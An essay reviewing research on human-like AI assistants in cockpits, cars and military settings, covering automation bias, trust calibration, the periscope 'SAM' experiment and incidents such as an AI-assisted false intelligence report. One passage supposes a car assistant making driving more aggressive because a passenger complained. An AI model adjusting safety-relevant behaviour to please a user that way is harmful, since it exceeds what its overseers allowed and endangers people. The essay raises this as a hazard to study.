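The pilot's mistake is to treat the assistant's silence as evidence of safety. Silence is evidence of safety only if the silent party would probably have mentioned a danger. If 20 of 1,000 flights like this one meet ice, and a good copilot notices and mentions it on 19 of them, the copilot is silent on 981 flights. Only one of those has ice, so when the copilot says nothing, the risk is about 1 in 1,000. The assistant can't detect ice and never mentions it on any of the 1,000 flights, so when it says nothing, the risk is still 1 in 50.

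Plain equipment can also mislead people in this way. Nurses, for example, may assume that sepsis software will flag every septic patient. Advocates of machine-like design would reply that people expect a human-like system to notice a wider range of things. Pilots don't expect an oil-pressure gauge to warn of ice, because the gauge is labeled with what it measures. An assistant that converses about anything has no label to limit what people infer when it gives no warning.

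Drivers ask talking systems about things the systems can't see. Bond, Choe and colleagues (2025), in *ChatGPT on the Road*, put 40 people in a driving simulator with CARA, a spoken assistant based on ChatGPT that had no view of the road. Drivers asked it why someone behind was honking, whether they could overtake the vehicle in front and whether they were supposed to go around some people. CARA failed to deal adequately with about 35 per cent of all requests, partly because of speech-recognition errors and a poor connection. Some of the questions were plainly meant to test CARA, so they don't prove that drivers believed it could see, but they do show that drivers will ask an assistant that can discuss traffic about the traffic around them.

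Bond and colleagues cite a 2008 comparison in which drivers made fewer errors while talking to a passenger than while talking on a hands-free phone. The passengers could see the road, and they paused or changed the subject when driving became difficult. An AI assistant without a camera cannot see the road, just as a phone caller cannot, even if it sounds like a passenger.

The assistant in a self-driving car may also have little information about the car. Hardin (2026), in *The Agent Is Not Your Driver*, points out that the characters carmakers put on dashboards are usually separate from the driving software. NIO, Mercedes-Benz and MINI already sell cars with such characters, mostly for entertainment and information, and Hardin expects them to answer more questions about driving. Such an assistant can only infer why the car braked from what the car does, as a passenger would, yet it speaks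 as if it were the car. Hardin presents no new data and notes that researchers have not studied how people react when they learn that the assistant and the driving software are separate.

Connecting the two systems more closely would make the explanations more accurate, but it would create another hazard. Hardin imagines a passenger complaining that the car is too cautious and the assistant responding by making it drive more aggressively. The FAA has reason to worry about pilots who think they can negotiate with a machine, and Hardin's example suggests that the danger could be greater if complaints really did change how the machine behaved.

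The theory of team situation awareness may need revising. *Visioning Human-Agentic AI Teaming* (2026) argues that the theory assumes tasks, goals and teammates' behaviour are limited enough for the team to reach a shared understanding of events. An AI system that acts in open-ended ways can break that assumption. The pilot in the cloud could then misjudge what the assistant is doing as well as what it can see.

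### Experiments with talking cars

To test this argument directly, researchers could give two groups the same aid with the same information, make one version more human-like, and measure what people know about their surroundings. They could measure this with the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique, a standard method of quizzing people on the current situation partway through a task. *Model Cards for AI Teammates* (2025) describes a game in which people working with an AI agent answered 48 such questions, including where they and the agent were on the map and how healthy each was. But that experiment compared ways of introducing people to the agent, so it didn't test the effect of human-likeness.

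The closest evidence comes from cars that drive themselves until they signal the driver to take over, and most of it favours a conversational assistant. In *Exploring the benefits of conversing with a digital voice assistant*, Mahajan, Large and colleagues had 24 people each take two automated drives, one with a voice assistant that talked about the traffic and the road and one without it. They then modelled how long the drivers took to resume control. *Small Talk, Big Impact?* (Cockram, Yu and colleagues, 2025) reports that these drivers were 39 per cent more likely to take over successfully with the assistant.

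Cockram and colleagues ran a study with a real automated car on a closed track. Near the end of a monotonous drive of about 50 minutes, 25 drivers talked for two minutes with Zoe, an assistant based on a language model, and 15 others did not. Drivers rated their own sleepiness from 1 to 9. The two groups' ratings did not differ significantly before the conversation. Afterwards, those who had talked to Zoe felt less sleepy than before, and significantly less sleepy than the others. All the drivers later had to take control of the car, but the researchers left this out of their analysis.

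Some reactions were less encouraging. One driver reached for the steering wheel when Zoe first spoke, then relaxed after realising that the voice wasn't a request to take over driving. Others said the conversation made it harder to concentrate on the road.

In the simulator study by Bond and colleagues, 40 people drove without automation. Each made one trip with CARA, one with an assistant that only played scripted remarks and one with no assistant. Both assistants had the same voice and expressed the same sympathy after each hazard, so the main difference was that CARA could hold a conversation. With CARA, drivers kept more steadily to their lane and accelerated and braked more evenly. Their average lane deviation was 0.21, against 0.25 in each of the other two conditions. Bond and colleagues had expected conversation to distract drivers. They did not measure situation awareness.

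Different human-like features can also have opposing effects. In another simulator experiment, 24 young drivers used assistants that spoke either conversationally or purely to inform, and that were either a voice alone or a small robot. Drivers took over at lower speed and held their lane more steadily after using the conversational assistants. The robots had higher trust scores than the voices alone, but drivers liked them less because they were visually distracting.

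These results count against the claim that human-like assistants generally make operators less alert. Conversation seems to help on a dull drive. It is less clear how much of the benefit comes from the assistant being human-like, since both comparisons were with silence. Zoe asked drivers what they could see around them, and the assistant in Mahajan and colleagues' study talked about traffic. A flat, mechanical voice giving the same prompts might have worked as well.

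The experiments also barely test the danger in the icing example, where a pilot has come to expect warnings from an assistant and is misled when it says nothing about a hazard it can't detect. In Bond and colleagues' simulator, the assistant commented after every planned hazard, so the study didn't test the effect of silence. Cockram and colleagues studied drowsiness, but even an alert driver can wrongly assume that someone else is watching for ice. The argument that human-like assistants harm situation awareness therefore describes a plausible mechanism but has little direct evidence behind it, and there is some evidence that talking can keep people alert.

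### Who was supposed to notice?

Flight crew members often hand duties to one another. When a captain says "you watch the weather", the duty passes to someone who can accept it and who will have to answer for neglecting it. A pilot who thinks of an assistant as a crew member may hand over a duty in the same way, but the software can't be held accountable, and its designer may never have intended it to do that job. In that case, the pilot believes the assistant is responsible for a task that the designer still expects the pilot to do.

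The FAA's remedy is to assign each duty explicitly. When automation takes over a human task, some responsibility moves from the operator to the designer, who must state what the system will do and what the crew must still do. In Halldale's *Sorry, Siri. Apologies, Alexa. You Cannot Be a Virtual Co-Pilot*, Avinash Pinto of the MITRE Corporation, who spoke at FAA meetings with industry in 2024, says that human names for AI can obscure this division. The FAA holds designers and maintainers accountable for an AI system unless the law assigns responsibility for it to someone else.

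In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) surveyed 272 AI experts about 24 kinds of risk. The experts broadly agreed that developers of general-purpose AI, governments, regulators and standards bodies were most responsible for dealing with the risks. They considered users and the public the most vulnerable. The survey covered AI in general, and its main findings don't address whether human-like design changes whom people blame.

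Calling AI a tool doesn't settle the matter either, and it can benefit the manufacturer. If the pilot is always the decision-maker, every accident can look like the pilot's mistake, even one in which the software gave bad advice with ten seconds left to act. Ryan (2026) reported in *Duffy* that US transportation secretary Sean Duffy has promised that AI in the national airspace will remain under human oversight. Such oversight establishes who has the final say, but not who is responsible for noticing a hazard such as ice.

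Responsibility can also blur around a machine with no human features, as it did around the sepsis alert in Henderson. And human teams often divide responsibility clearly, as flight crews do when one pilot flies and the other monitors. The problem arises when no one specifies who does what. Calling a machine a colleague makes that omission easier to overlook, because people assume a colleague already knows the job.

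### A teammate with known limits

Defenders of teamwork reply that operators can call a machine a teammate and still know what it can't do. A police officer may regard a search dog as a partner, and be devoted to it, without overestimating its abilities. Good handlers know their dog's weaknesses because they have worked closely with it. Nass's experiments suggested that friendly language need not reflect a false belief.

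Bond and colleagues' results give this reply some support. Some drivers asked CARA whether it enjoyed its job or wished it could leave the car, others tested it by asking for two plus two, and a few never spoke to it. Drivers reported much more emotional trust in CARA than in the scripted assistant (3.77 against 2.63), but their cognitive trust, which concerns reliability and competence, hardly differed (4.82 against 4.64). They seem to have warmed to CARA without concluding that it was much more dependable. On a separate questionnaire, however, they rated it as more competent (5.03 against 4.29), even though it had failed about a third of their requests.

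A person may also know a machine's limits but fail to apply that knowledge when busy, as Eun-Ju Lee's experiment with a flattering computer suggests. The drivers in the simulator gave their ratings after the drive, when they had time to think. A pilot who would say in a classroom that the assistant can't detect ice may forget this during a difficult approach, while a calm voice reads out the wind.

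## The case for human-like signals

A human copilot who is unsure of something usually sounds unsure, and the captain hears it. An automated voice that sounds equally calm whether its data is good or bad deprives the pilot of that cue. Some researchers therefore want better human-like signals in safety-critical systems, rather than simply fewer. They judge a feature by whether it gives the operator information about the machine, which a hesitant tone might do and a friendly face probably doesn't.

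### Trust as prediction

Carter and colleagues, who built the periscope simulation, base this view on their Human-Automation Trust Expectation Model. The model builds on the idea in cognitive science that the brain constantly predicts what will happen next. An operator predicts how an aid will perform in the present conditions, then compares that prediction with what the aid does. The operator becomes more confident in the next prediction if the aid behaves as expected, and less confident if it doesn't. The operator also learns something from each comparison about when the aid works and when it fails.

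Carter and colleagues define trust as a person's confidence in their ability to predict the aid's errors. This is narrower than Lee and See's definition, and a little odd. By this definition, someone who knows that a pressure gauge always reads ten units too high trusts the gauge, because they can predict its errors perfectly and correct them by subtracting ten. Most people would say that this person understands the gauge. Researchers also disagree about "trust calibration", which *How do we assess the trustworthiness of AI* (2025) describes as "heterogeneously defined and measured". For safety, the label matters less than whether operators can foresee a machine's errors, because operators who can are hard to mislead.

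In the model, every other factor affects trust by making errors easier or harder to predict. An operator can tell from a record of 99 correct answers in 100 that errors are rare, but not when the next one will come. Carter and colleagues expect trust based on such a record to be brittle, because an unexpected error damages trust more than an expected one would.

The same reasoning applies to human-like features. A face doesn't indicate when an aid will fail, so it should make no lasting difference to how well people use the aid, though it may raise their expectations at first. Carter and colleagues cite a study in which newcomers reported more trust in robots that moved their heads like people, but this difference disappeared once they understood what the robots could do. A doubtful tone of voice should help if the aid uses it when it is more likely to be wrong.

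A warning light that came on when errors occurred should also help, since the model applies to any medium. Carter and colleagues claim that human-like signals have the advantage of being quick and natural to interpret. They cite a 2013 driving study by Beller, Heesen and Vollrath, in which a semi-automated car displayed a shrugging cartoon figure when it was uncertain. Drivers who had the figure trusted the car more, matched their trust to its performance better and responded faster than drivers without it.

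### The periscope experiment

Carter and colleagues tested the model on 98 undergraduates at the University of Western Australia. Each student looked at 96 ships through the simulated periscope. An aid called SAM announced whether each ship was a warship or a merchant vessel, and which of eight directions it was heading. The student either accepted the advice or rejected it and entered both answers by hand, then immediately learned whether the answer was correct.

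The students didn't know that SAM was right about only 48 of the 96 ships, but the researchers told all of them that it worked well in clear conditions, poorly in haze and even worse in fog, especially at long range.

The researchers varied SAM's appearance and voice separately. Some students saw an avatar, a humanoid robot face that 50 online workers had picked out of ten as the most competent and trustworthy. The others saw a camera lens modelled on HAL 9000, the computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*. The voice was always a recording of the same man, altered to sound slightly robotic, and it came in three versions:

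- The monotone voice had no inflection.
- The random voice rose on one part of each answer, as in a question, and fell on the other, with no connection to which part was right.
- The informative voice fell on whatever SAM had right and rose on whatever it had wrong.

Students with the informative voice also had extra training. The researchers explained that SAM could express certainty and uncertainty, and had the students practise until they could tell the two inflections apart.

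Carter and colleagues kept the data of 93 students after discarding three who failed attention checks and two who took more than two hours over a session that averaged 33 minutes. Students rated their confidence from 1 to 7 each time they accepted SAM's advice, and rated SAM's human-likeness and their trust in it at the end. The table gives the average results for each voice.

| Voice | Rated human-likeness | Stated trust | Confidence in accepted advice | d′ |
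|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monotone | 0.93 | 4.55 | 4.99 | 2.06 |
| Random | 1.65 | 4.90 | 4.97 | 2.16 |
| Informative | 2.02 | 5.39 | 5.79 | 4.54 |

The difference in d′ is large. With a d′ of 2.06, a student with no bias towards accepting or rejecting would accept about 41 of the 48 correct recommendations and 7 of the 48 wrong ones. With a d′ of 4.54, the same student would accept about 47 of the correct ones and at most one of the wrong ones.

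Practice also helped the informative group, whose d′ rose from 3.16 for the first 16 ships to 3.85 for the last 16. In the random group it barely changed (1.59 to 1.70), and the rise in the monotone group (1.63 to 2.13) was too uncertain to count as evidence of learning. Carter and colleagues calculated d′ for 16 ships at a time, which probably lowered the values because d′ can't go as high with so few decisions.

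Appearance made little difference. Average d′ was 3.06 with the avatar and 2.87 with the lens, and stated trust was 4.93 with both.

Comparing the random and monotone voices is the cleanest test of human-likeness alone. Students found the random voice clearly more human-like but used SAM no better or worse with it. This is mildly reassuring for anyone who fears that a human-sounding voice impairs judgment. But Carter and colleagues report d′ but not the response bias c, so the random voice could have made students more willing to accept both kinds of advice, and these results would not show it.

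Stated trust was a poor guide to performance. Students with the informative voice had more than twice the d′ of those with the random voice, but the evidence that they trusted SAM more was negligible by the researchers' standard. The correlation between students' stated trust in SAM and how well they used it was −0.001 in the random group and 0.57 in the informative group. People may need a usable sign of a machine's errors before their opinion of it reflects how well they are using it.

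### Information the students already had

The students who heard the monotone voice could also have predicted SAM's errors, because the errors followed a strict pattern. SAM was always right in clear weather and always wrong in fog. It was also right for 67 per cent of near ships and 33 per cent of distant ones, which is possible only if, in haze, it was right about every near ship and wrong about every distant one. A student who worked this out could have scored perfectly without listening to the tone.

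Students without the informative voice did far worse. Someone who accepted all the advice in clear weather, rejected it all in fog and tossed a coin in haze would accept 40 of the 48 correct recommendations and 8 of the wrong ones, for a d′ of 1.93. The monotone group averaged 2.06, which is only slightly better, though its members could also inspect the ships for themselves and may not have followed this rule.

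This strengthens the case for signals more than Carter and colleagues' own account does. They explain the monotone group's results by saying that its voice gave no help in predicting errors. That is true of the voice, but the students could also see the weather and the distance. The informative voice spared students the trouble of combining the two. Busy operators can forget what they know about a machine's limits, but they hear a doubtful tone along with the advice.

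### Perfect doubt

The tone of the informative voice rose on every wrong answer and never on a right one, so a student could ignore the ship and follow the tone. An aid that could detect its own errors this accurately would hardly need an operator to catch them, because it could leave those answers blank.

Real systems can only estimate their own uncertainty. Suppose SAM had sounded doubtful about 80 per cent of its wrong answers and 20 per cent of its right ones. A student who accepted advice whenever SAM sounded sure would have had a d′ of 0.84 + 0.84 = 1.68, which is lower than the students achieved with no inflection. The tone would have had to be correct about 85 per cent of the time to match them. Students could do better by combining an imperfect tone with their own judgment than by using either alone, but the experiment did not measure how well people do this.

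A fallible tone would also sometimes give a wrong answer in a confident voice, which these students never encountered. After 96 ships on which the confident voice was always right, an operator would have little reason to check. Chatbots that hedge in words have the same problem.

Training may account for part of the result, since only the informative group learned what the inflections meant. That was a sensible way to test whether people can use such a signal, but it weakens the claim that they understand it naturally. Many Australians end ordinary statements on a rising note, so an untrained Australian listener might not have taken one as a sign of doubt.

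The most important comparison that Carter and colleagues didn't test is a monotone SAM with a plain signal, such as a yellow light beside each doubtful answer. The light would have carried the same information, and by their model it should also have improved d′. The experiment therefore shows that information about errors is very valuable, but not that a human-like voice is the best way to deliver it. The voice has the practical advantage of leaving the eyes free for the periscope, but a simple beep would do that too.

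The finding on appearance is weaker than it looks, because the students didn't see the avatar as more human than the camera lens. They gave the avatar an average human-likeness rating of 1.46 and the lens 1.56. Carter and colleagues suspected that people can't use such a scale well without something to compare, so they showed both pictures to 17 other people, who rated the avatar far more human-like (a total score of 16.1 against 9.9). But each student in the main experiment had seen only one picture, as an operator would. If the avatar didn't seem human to them, its lack of effect on their decisions is weak evidence about faces that do seem human. SAM also had a man's name and voice in every condition, so the aid was fairly human-like even when shown as a lens.

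In two other experiments, described in *Do not fear your robot overlords*, people watched a video of a crime and then read a witness statement containing false details, supposedly prepared by a robot. The robot looked human, mechanical or something in between, but its appearance made no difference to how far the statement misled people.

Carter and colleagues present their results as a partial answer to Shneiderman, who advises against human form in machines because it encourages overtrust. They think an operator can regard SAM as a tool and still benefit from its tone of voice. That seems right, and it narrows the disagreement considerably, because Shneiderman could accept a rising inflection as a kind of gauge and Carter and colleagues do not defend the face.

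### Trust that survives errors

Supporters of human-like design also cite evidence that people are more forgiving of human-like machines. In *Almost Human*, de Visser, Monfort and colleagues (2016) ran three experiments in which a computer, an avatar or a human agent gave people advice that gradually became less reliable. Trust in the more human-like agents declined less, which the researchers call trust resilience. This effect was stronger when there was more uncertainty.

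Resilience is useful if an error is a one-off and dangerous if it is the start of a breakdown. Suppose an aid in a control room normally gives 95 correct answers in 100, but on one shift in 100 a faulty sensor cuts this to 50. At the start of a shift, the chance that the sensor has failed is 1 per cent. If the aid's first answer is wrong, the chance rises to about 9 per cent:

(0.01 × 0.50) ÷ (0.01 × 0.50 + 0.99 × 0.05) ≈ 0.09

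If the second answer is wrong too, it rises to about 50 per cent, and after a third wrong answer to 91 per cent. An operator should therefore keep using the aid after one error and stop after three. A human-like voice prevents disuse if it stops someone from abandoning a good aid too early, but it causes overtrust if it keeps them using the aid after the third error.

In the 2016 experiments the advice was getting worse, so people were right to lose trust. The slower decline in trust might still have been an improvement if people lost trust in the computer faster than its accuracy fell. To tell whether it was, one has to compare trust with reliability at each stage, not just show that trust fell less.

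The third finding of de Visser and colleagues complicates the argument for human-like appearance. When the agents also tried to repair trust as people do after a mistake, the differences between the computer, the avatar and the human largely disappeared, so behaviour can have much the same effect as appearance. The expectation model implies that the content of the repair should matter a great deal. An aid that explains "I misread the ship because of the haze" helps the operator predict the next error, while one that only apologises may keep trust up without giving any reason for it.

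The basic effect is also uncertain. *Trust Resilience in Pedagogical Agents* describes a replication in which 60 people guessed the meanings of 96 foreign words with advice from a human, a robot, a smart speaker and a computer. The advice became less reliable in steps, from always right to always wrong. Trust fell differently for different agents, but there was little evidence that it was resilient for any of them. Guessing vocabulary is a low-stakes task, and the result doesn't refute the earlier experiments, but it makes them a weak basis for designing a cockpit.

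Trust can also recover without the help of a human-like agent. In *How Can I Trust You?*, Ebinger, Neuhuber and Kubicek (2025) had drivers use a simulated car that drove itself under certain conditions, and made the automation fail early or late in one of the drives. Trust dropped at once and later recovered fully. Drivers also watched the system more closely while the failure lasted. This seems healthier than resilience, because the drivers were more watchful when they needed to be and later went back to using a system that worked.

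### Teammates without faces

The case for human-AI teaming rests on how good colleagues behave. *Human-AI Teaming* (2022), a US National Academies study for the Air Force Research Laboratory, describes a team as an interdependent group whose members have their own roles and work towards a common goal. An AI system can belong to a team if it takes on a role and others depend on how it performs. Despite objections to the word "teammate", the committee thinks it needn't imply humanness, and prefers to compare human-AI teams with human-animal teams. It also thinks a team can include an AI and remain under human control.

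The committee largely agrees with the sceptics about human-like design. It thinks that encouraging anthropomorphism by giving AI human-like features is misleading. It even doubts that ordinary language is the best medium for a team, because it is ambiguous. Aviators and soldiers already use brevity codes, and people work well with animals through signals and observed behaviour. When the committee wrote, machines still had trouble understanding natural language. Language models have since removed much of that difficulty, but ordinary language is still ambiguous.

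The committee wants team research to provide guidance on coordination, meaning who needs which information and when. One experiment it describes shows why coordination is separate from conversation. A synthetic teammate joined two people in controlling a remotely piloted aircraft. It could communicate with them in restricted natural language, but it didn't anticipate what they needed to know. They had to ask, which delayed their work on targets. The people then began to communicate as the machine did, and coordination broke down across the whole team. The same research found that a synthetic teammate with good timing could improve the team's coordination by example.

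A terse assistant that passes on the right fact at the right moment can therefore be a better teammate than a talkative one. This fits the periscope results, in which SAM's voice was useful for the information it gave students. Still, the committee lists as an open question whether methods developed for teams of people, or of people and animals, suit teams that include AI.

The European regulator, EASA, has gone further in turning the idea into requirements. Its 2024 concept paper on machine learning forecasts that AI systems "will soon become teammates" and distinguishes cooperation from collaboration. In cooperation, the system helps the operator achieve the operator's own goal, with tasks divided in advance. In collaboration, the two share a goal and can redistribute tasks as they go, so communication becomes essential. EASA's example of collaboration is a virtual copilot in a single-pilot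 aircraft.

EASA sometimes describes AI systems in human terms. It expects pilots to need explanations to negotiate with a collaborating system, whereas the FAA wants them to understand that they can't negotiate with one. But EASA also warns that these systems have only a "situation representation", and says it uses "shared situation awareness" for ease of reading. It requires each task to belong to either the pilot or the system at any moment, never both. The FAA similarly asks designers to assign duties explicitly.

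In its concept paper, EASA also asks for the kind of information that made SAM's voice useful. Designers should monitor whether a system is operating in the conditions it was built for, and the confidence level of its output. Training should prepare operators to deal with the results, and they should learn of unsafe conditions in time to act. EASA lists the predictability of a system's decisions among the factors that affect trust. It recognises that a long explanation can be useless in an emergency because an operator has no time to absorb it. A change of tone takes no extra time, but EASA's requirements would also allow a symbol or a short message.

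These documents are still being developed into binding rules. *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness*, EASA's terms of reference, makes the 2024 paper the basis for the agency's rulemaking on AI. EASA (2026) opened a proposed successor to that paper for comment until August, adding systems that may operate with no human present. In a September paper for Asian and Pacific aviation authorities, EASA (2026) acknowledged that operators may trust AI too much or too little, and warned that "simply placing a human 'in the loop' is not enough." It suggests that regulators ask whether the role a designer gives to the human is realistic when things go wrong.

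EASA's own example of collaboration shows how much may depend on the right signal. The AI system controls the aircraft's speed, including the throttles, while the pilot controls its attitude and trim. If ice formed on the wings, the system would add power to overcome the extra drag. The airspeed would stay steady, so the pilot would miss a drop that might have hinted at the ice. But even without an ice detector, the system could compare the power it was using with the power the aircraft should need, and report the difference. "I'm using more power than I should need" might prompt the pilot to look out at the wings with a torch. A caption reading "POWER ABOVE EXPECTED" might work just as well, and the expectation model gives no reason to prefer either message if the pilot understands both.

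## The case that automation itself is the cause

Human-factors researchers have argued for decades that people who supervise reliable machines tend to stop checking them, whatever the machines look or sound like. A pilot who has stopped checking can miss a caption reading "POWER ABOVE EXPECTED". If the researchers are right, overreliance comes from the job of supervising, so removing an assistant's name or giving it a hesitant voice would do little to reduce it.

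### The ironies of automation

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) is the best-known statement of this view. Bainbridge, a psychologist, wrote mainly about process plants, such as chemical works, where computers had taken over much of the control. Designers who consider operators unreliable automate what they can and leave operators the rest, which usually includes noticing that the automation has failed and taking over from it. Bainbridge argued that automation makes people worse at both tasks.

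Taking over from an automated system requires skill, and skill fades without practice. Experienced operators can move a process to a new level with few adjustments, and the output settles quickly, while beginners repeatedly overshoot and correct. An expert who has only watched a screen for several years may have become a beginner. That operator will have to take control when something has already gone wrong, which requires more skill than usual. The operator also lacks a current picture of the plant. Manual operators might come in 15 to 30 minutes before taking control to get a feel for what the process was doing, but an operator responding to an alarm has no time to do this.

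Noticing a failure is hard because little happens most of the time. Studies of vigilance had found that even highly motivated people can't watch an uneventful display effectively for more than about half an hour. Plants therefore use alarms, but somebody has to notice when an alarm stops working, and operators don't watch closely for that when everything has run well for a long time. A traditional remedy is to make the operator keep a log, but Bainbridge objected that "people can write down numbers without noticing what they are." Automation can also hide a fault by correcting for it, as the automatic throttles would in the icing example, until the fault is too large to control.

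Even an attentive operator may be unable to judge the machine. A plant installs a computer because it makes some decisions faster or better than a person, and then asks a person to check those decisions, which Bainbridge called an impossible task.

As an aid becomes more reliable, its operator gets less practice in catching errors and becomes less useful as a check. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that an operator must approve 11,000 of an aid's decisions each year. If the aid is wrong once in 20 decisions, the operator sees 550 errors a year, which is plenty of practice, but an operator who catches nine in ten still lets 55 through. If the aid is wrong once in 20,000, the operator sees about one error every two years, and an operator who approves everything lets it through. The second aid is a hundred times safer, even though its operator no longer works as a check. But managers may still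 count that operator as a safeguard, and so accept a risk of catastrophe that they would otherwise have refused.

This argument applies whether or not the machine seems human. It also doesn't imply that people always rely too much on automation. Bainbridge mentions a plant where operators switched the process to manual on the night shift unless managers were present. Bainbridge also cites a 1980 study in which a computer aid made performance worse because operators still made the decisions themselves and checking the aid added to their work.

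### An aid with no face or voice

Bainbridge's argument relied on other people's data. A direct test requires two groups doing the same task, one with automation and one without. *Automation*, Skitka's report for NASA, describes such an experiment with 80 students on simulated flights. Each student used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target while watching some gauges and a map. The student also had to press a button each of the 100 times a gauge entered its red zone or the aircraft passed a waypoint.

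Half the students had an aid that displayed messages in one corner of the screen, telling them what had happened and which button to press. The aid was not humanlike. The researchers made it fail on 12 events. On six it displayed nothing, and on the other six it recommended something that the instruments contradicted. They had told the students that the aid could make mistakes and that the instruments were always right.

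| Average result | With the aid | Without the aid |
|---|---|---|
| Missed, of the 6 events the aid didn't report | 2.44 | 0.18 |
| Wrong recommendations followed, of 6 | 3.92 | – |
| Correct responses, of the other 88 events | 83.03 | 71.85 |
| Correct responses, of all 100 events | 88.67 | 83.68 |

The students with the aid missed about 41 per cent of the events that it failed to report, compared with 3 per cent for students who had never had one. Wrong recommendations led to even more errors. Almost a quarter of the students followed all six, and only one followed none.

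But the students with the aid did better overall. They got about 11 more of the 88 ordinary events right and, by subtraction, about 6 fewer of the 12 on which the aid failed. The aid was therefore worth having unless a mistake on one of those 12 did more than about 1.8 times as much harm as a mistake on an ordinary event. In a cockpit it easily might, because the unusual situations in which an aid fails can also be the most dangerous.

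The aid reported 94 per cent of events, but the students estimated about 81 per cent, and they underestimated the accuracy of its recommendations by a similar amount. They still relied on it too much, so by this measure overreliance doesn't require overtrust. They may have found it too much trouble to check a gauge while busy with a joystick. In later experiments, some people made the same mistake because they saw a contradictory reading and discounted it, while others looked straight at the reading without taking it in.

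The students used the aid for little more than an hour, and nobody was hurt when they ignored a gauge. But professional experience may not prevent such mistakes. Skitka's collaborator Kathleen Mosier and her colleagues found that experienced pilots were more prone to errors of omission.

### A guide robot in the smoke

Paul Robinette and colleagues at Georgia Tech tested whether people would trust a robot in an emergency (*Overtrust of Robots in Emergency Evacuation Scenarios*, 2016). Twenty-six people followed a robot to a meeting room, one at a time. For half of them, the robot navigated poorly. Some minutes later, artificial smoke filled the corridor and an alarm went off. The robot, a wheeled machine with lights and two pointing arms, directed each person to an unfamiliar exit at the back of the building instead of the door they had come in by.

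All 26 participants followed the robot, including the 13 who had just seen it fail. Thirteen is a small enough group that, even if one person in five would refuse to follow such a robot, all 13 would follow it about 5 per cent of the time. Even so, the earlier failure put off far fewer people than one might expect. In a small follow-up, the robot pointed to a dark room with no visible exit, and most people still didn't leave the way they had come in.

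The emergency seems to have mattered. Computerworld (2016) reported that in other experiments, where there was no emergency, participants did not trust a robot that had made mistakes. Robinette compared people's trust in the robot during the emergency to drivers' faith in satellite navigation, and was surprised that they extended that faith to robots.

The study is good evidence that people will follow a machine that has no face or personality. It is weaker evidence that human-likeness is irrelevant, because a robot that moves around and points with its arms is more like a person than an exit sign is, and the researchers didn't compare the two. People also had some reason to follow the robot. It carried a sign identifying it as an emergency guide, it pointed to a real exit, and they might reasonably have thought it had information about the fire that they lacked.

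### Doctors and wrong advice

In a 2023 experiment, Thomas Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. Each suggestion was a category on the standard scale for breast images, with no personality. When the suggestion was right, radiologists at every level of experience chose the correct category about 80 per cent of the time. When it was wrong, the least experienced were correct about 20 per cent of the time and the most experienced about 46 per cent.

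*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi et al., 2025) reports a randomised trial of 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of training in AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. The doctors diagnosed six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT. For half the doctors, the researchers had planted errors in the recommendations for three of the cases. Assessors who didn't know which doctors had received the errors marked everyone's reasoning.

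The doctors given flawed recommendations averaged 73.3 per cent, and the others averaged 84.9 per cent. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points. If the planted errors affected only the three cases that contained them, scores on those cases must have fallen by about 23 points, twice the raw difference.

Automation bias explains only part of that fall. The comparison group had correct advice on all six cases, so the other doctors were both misled and deprived of help. A third group working without AI would have shown how much of the loss came from bad advice and how much from the lack of good advice. The trial also can't rule out that ChatGPT's fluent prose made its errors more persuasive. The mammogram study can rule this out for its own results, because the advice was a category on a scale rather than prose.

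### The Chinese ship

In the spring of 2026, during the US war with Iran, an intelligence report circulated in the American military that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components for a nuclear weapons programme. The military prepared to intercept the ship. On September 18, Lillis and Cohen revealed in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (CNN, 2026) that the report was false and that an analyst had produced it with the help of AI.

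Ynet's *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship* (2026) summarises CNN's reporting on the analyst, who worked for Special Operations Command. The analyst gave a chatbot intelligence from the command's Pacific branch in Hawaii about the ship's cargo manifest. The system combined open sources with classified signals intelligence and misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to format the findings as a standard intelligence report, and circulated the result.

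According to the CNN story excerpted in Slashdot's *Fake AI Intelligence Almost Made the US Military Start a War* (2026), armed personnel were preparing to board the ship and military aircraft were already in the air when officials "dug deeper." They found that the analyst had used AI and that the chatbot had got the cargo wrong. One source told CNN that the report "almost started a war."

CNN could not establish what the ship was carrying, or whether the chatbot was a commercial product or a government one. The published accounts don't explain what made the officials look again, whether the chatbot's output indicated any uncertainty, or what checks the analyst did. The story also depends on anonymous sources. The Pentagon did not respond to CNN, and The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026) adds that US Central Command did not immediately answer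 a request for comment. Three senior Democratic senators have asked that inspectors general get unrestricted access to examine the incident. According to IANS's *Senators seek probe of US military AI failures* (2026), the material the senators released did not independently establish what happened.

Keating (2026), in *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks*, says the case looks like a textbook example of automation bias. That may be true of the analyst, but to be sure we would need to know whether the analyst ignored contrary evidence, or could have checked the answer and didn't. It doesn't fit the people who prepared to board the ship, who were relying on what looked like a colleague's work. They apparently learned of the chatbot only when they looked into the report, so they can't have been deferring to a machine, let alone one that seemed human.

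The second use of AI therefore endangered the ship as much as the first. Schuler (2026), in *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports*, points out that the familiar format apparently made the flawed analysis look like a conventional intelligence product. Readers of such reports have learned to assume that somebody has weighed the sources, and they still trusted the format when that was no longer true.

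### Lavender

The Israeli outlet *+972 Magazine* reported that, early in the war in Gaza, Israeli personnel often acted as a "rubber stamp" for Lavender, an AI system that flagged people as suspected members of Hamas and other armed groups. Keating recounts that they did so despite evidence that the system was wrong up to 10 per cent of the time. The magazine's sources said they spent about 20 seconds on each target before authorising a strike, mostly to confirm that the person was a man. The Israeli military disputes this account. It denies using AI to identify terrorists and has described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence.

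If the sources are right, the reviewers could hardly have told good recommendations from bad. Checking that a target is male exposes an error only when the system has marked a woman. A man the system had wrongly marked as a fighter would pass as easily as a real fighter, so for men the reviewers' sensitivity, d′, would have been close to zero. A more sceptical reviewer with the same 20 seconds and the same single check would have been no better at telling the two apart, and could have approved fewer wrong targets only by approving fewer targets altogether.

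### Explanations that don't involve human-likeness

No published account shows that anthropomorphism caused the ship incident or the approvals of Lavender's targets. Journalists and experts have proposed several other explanations, and each would apply equally to a machine that nobody saw as humanlike.

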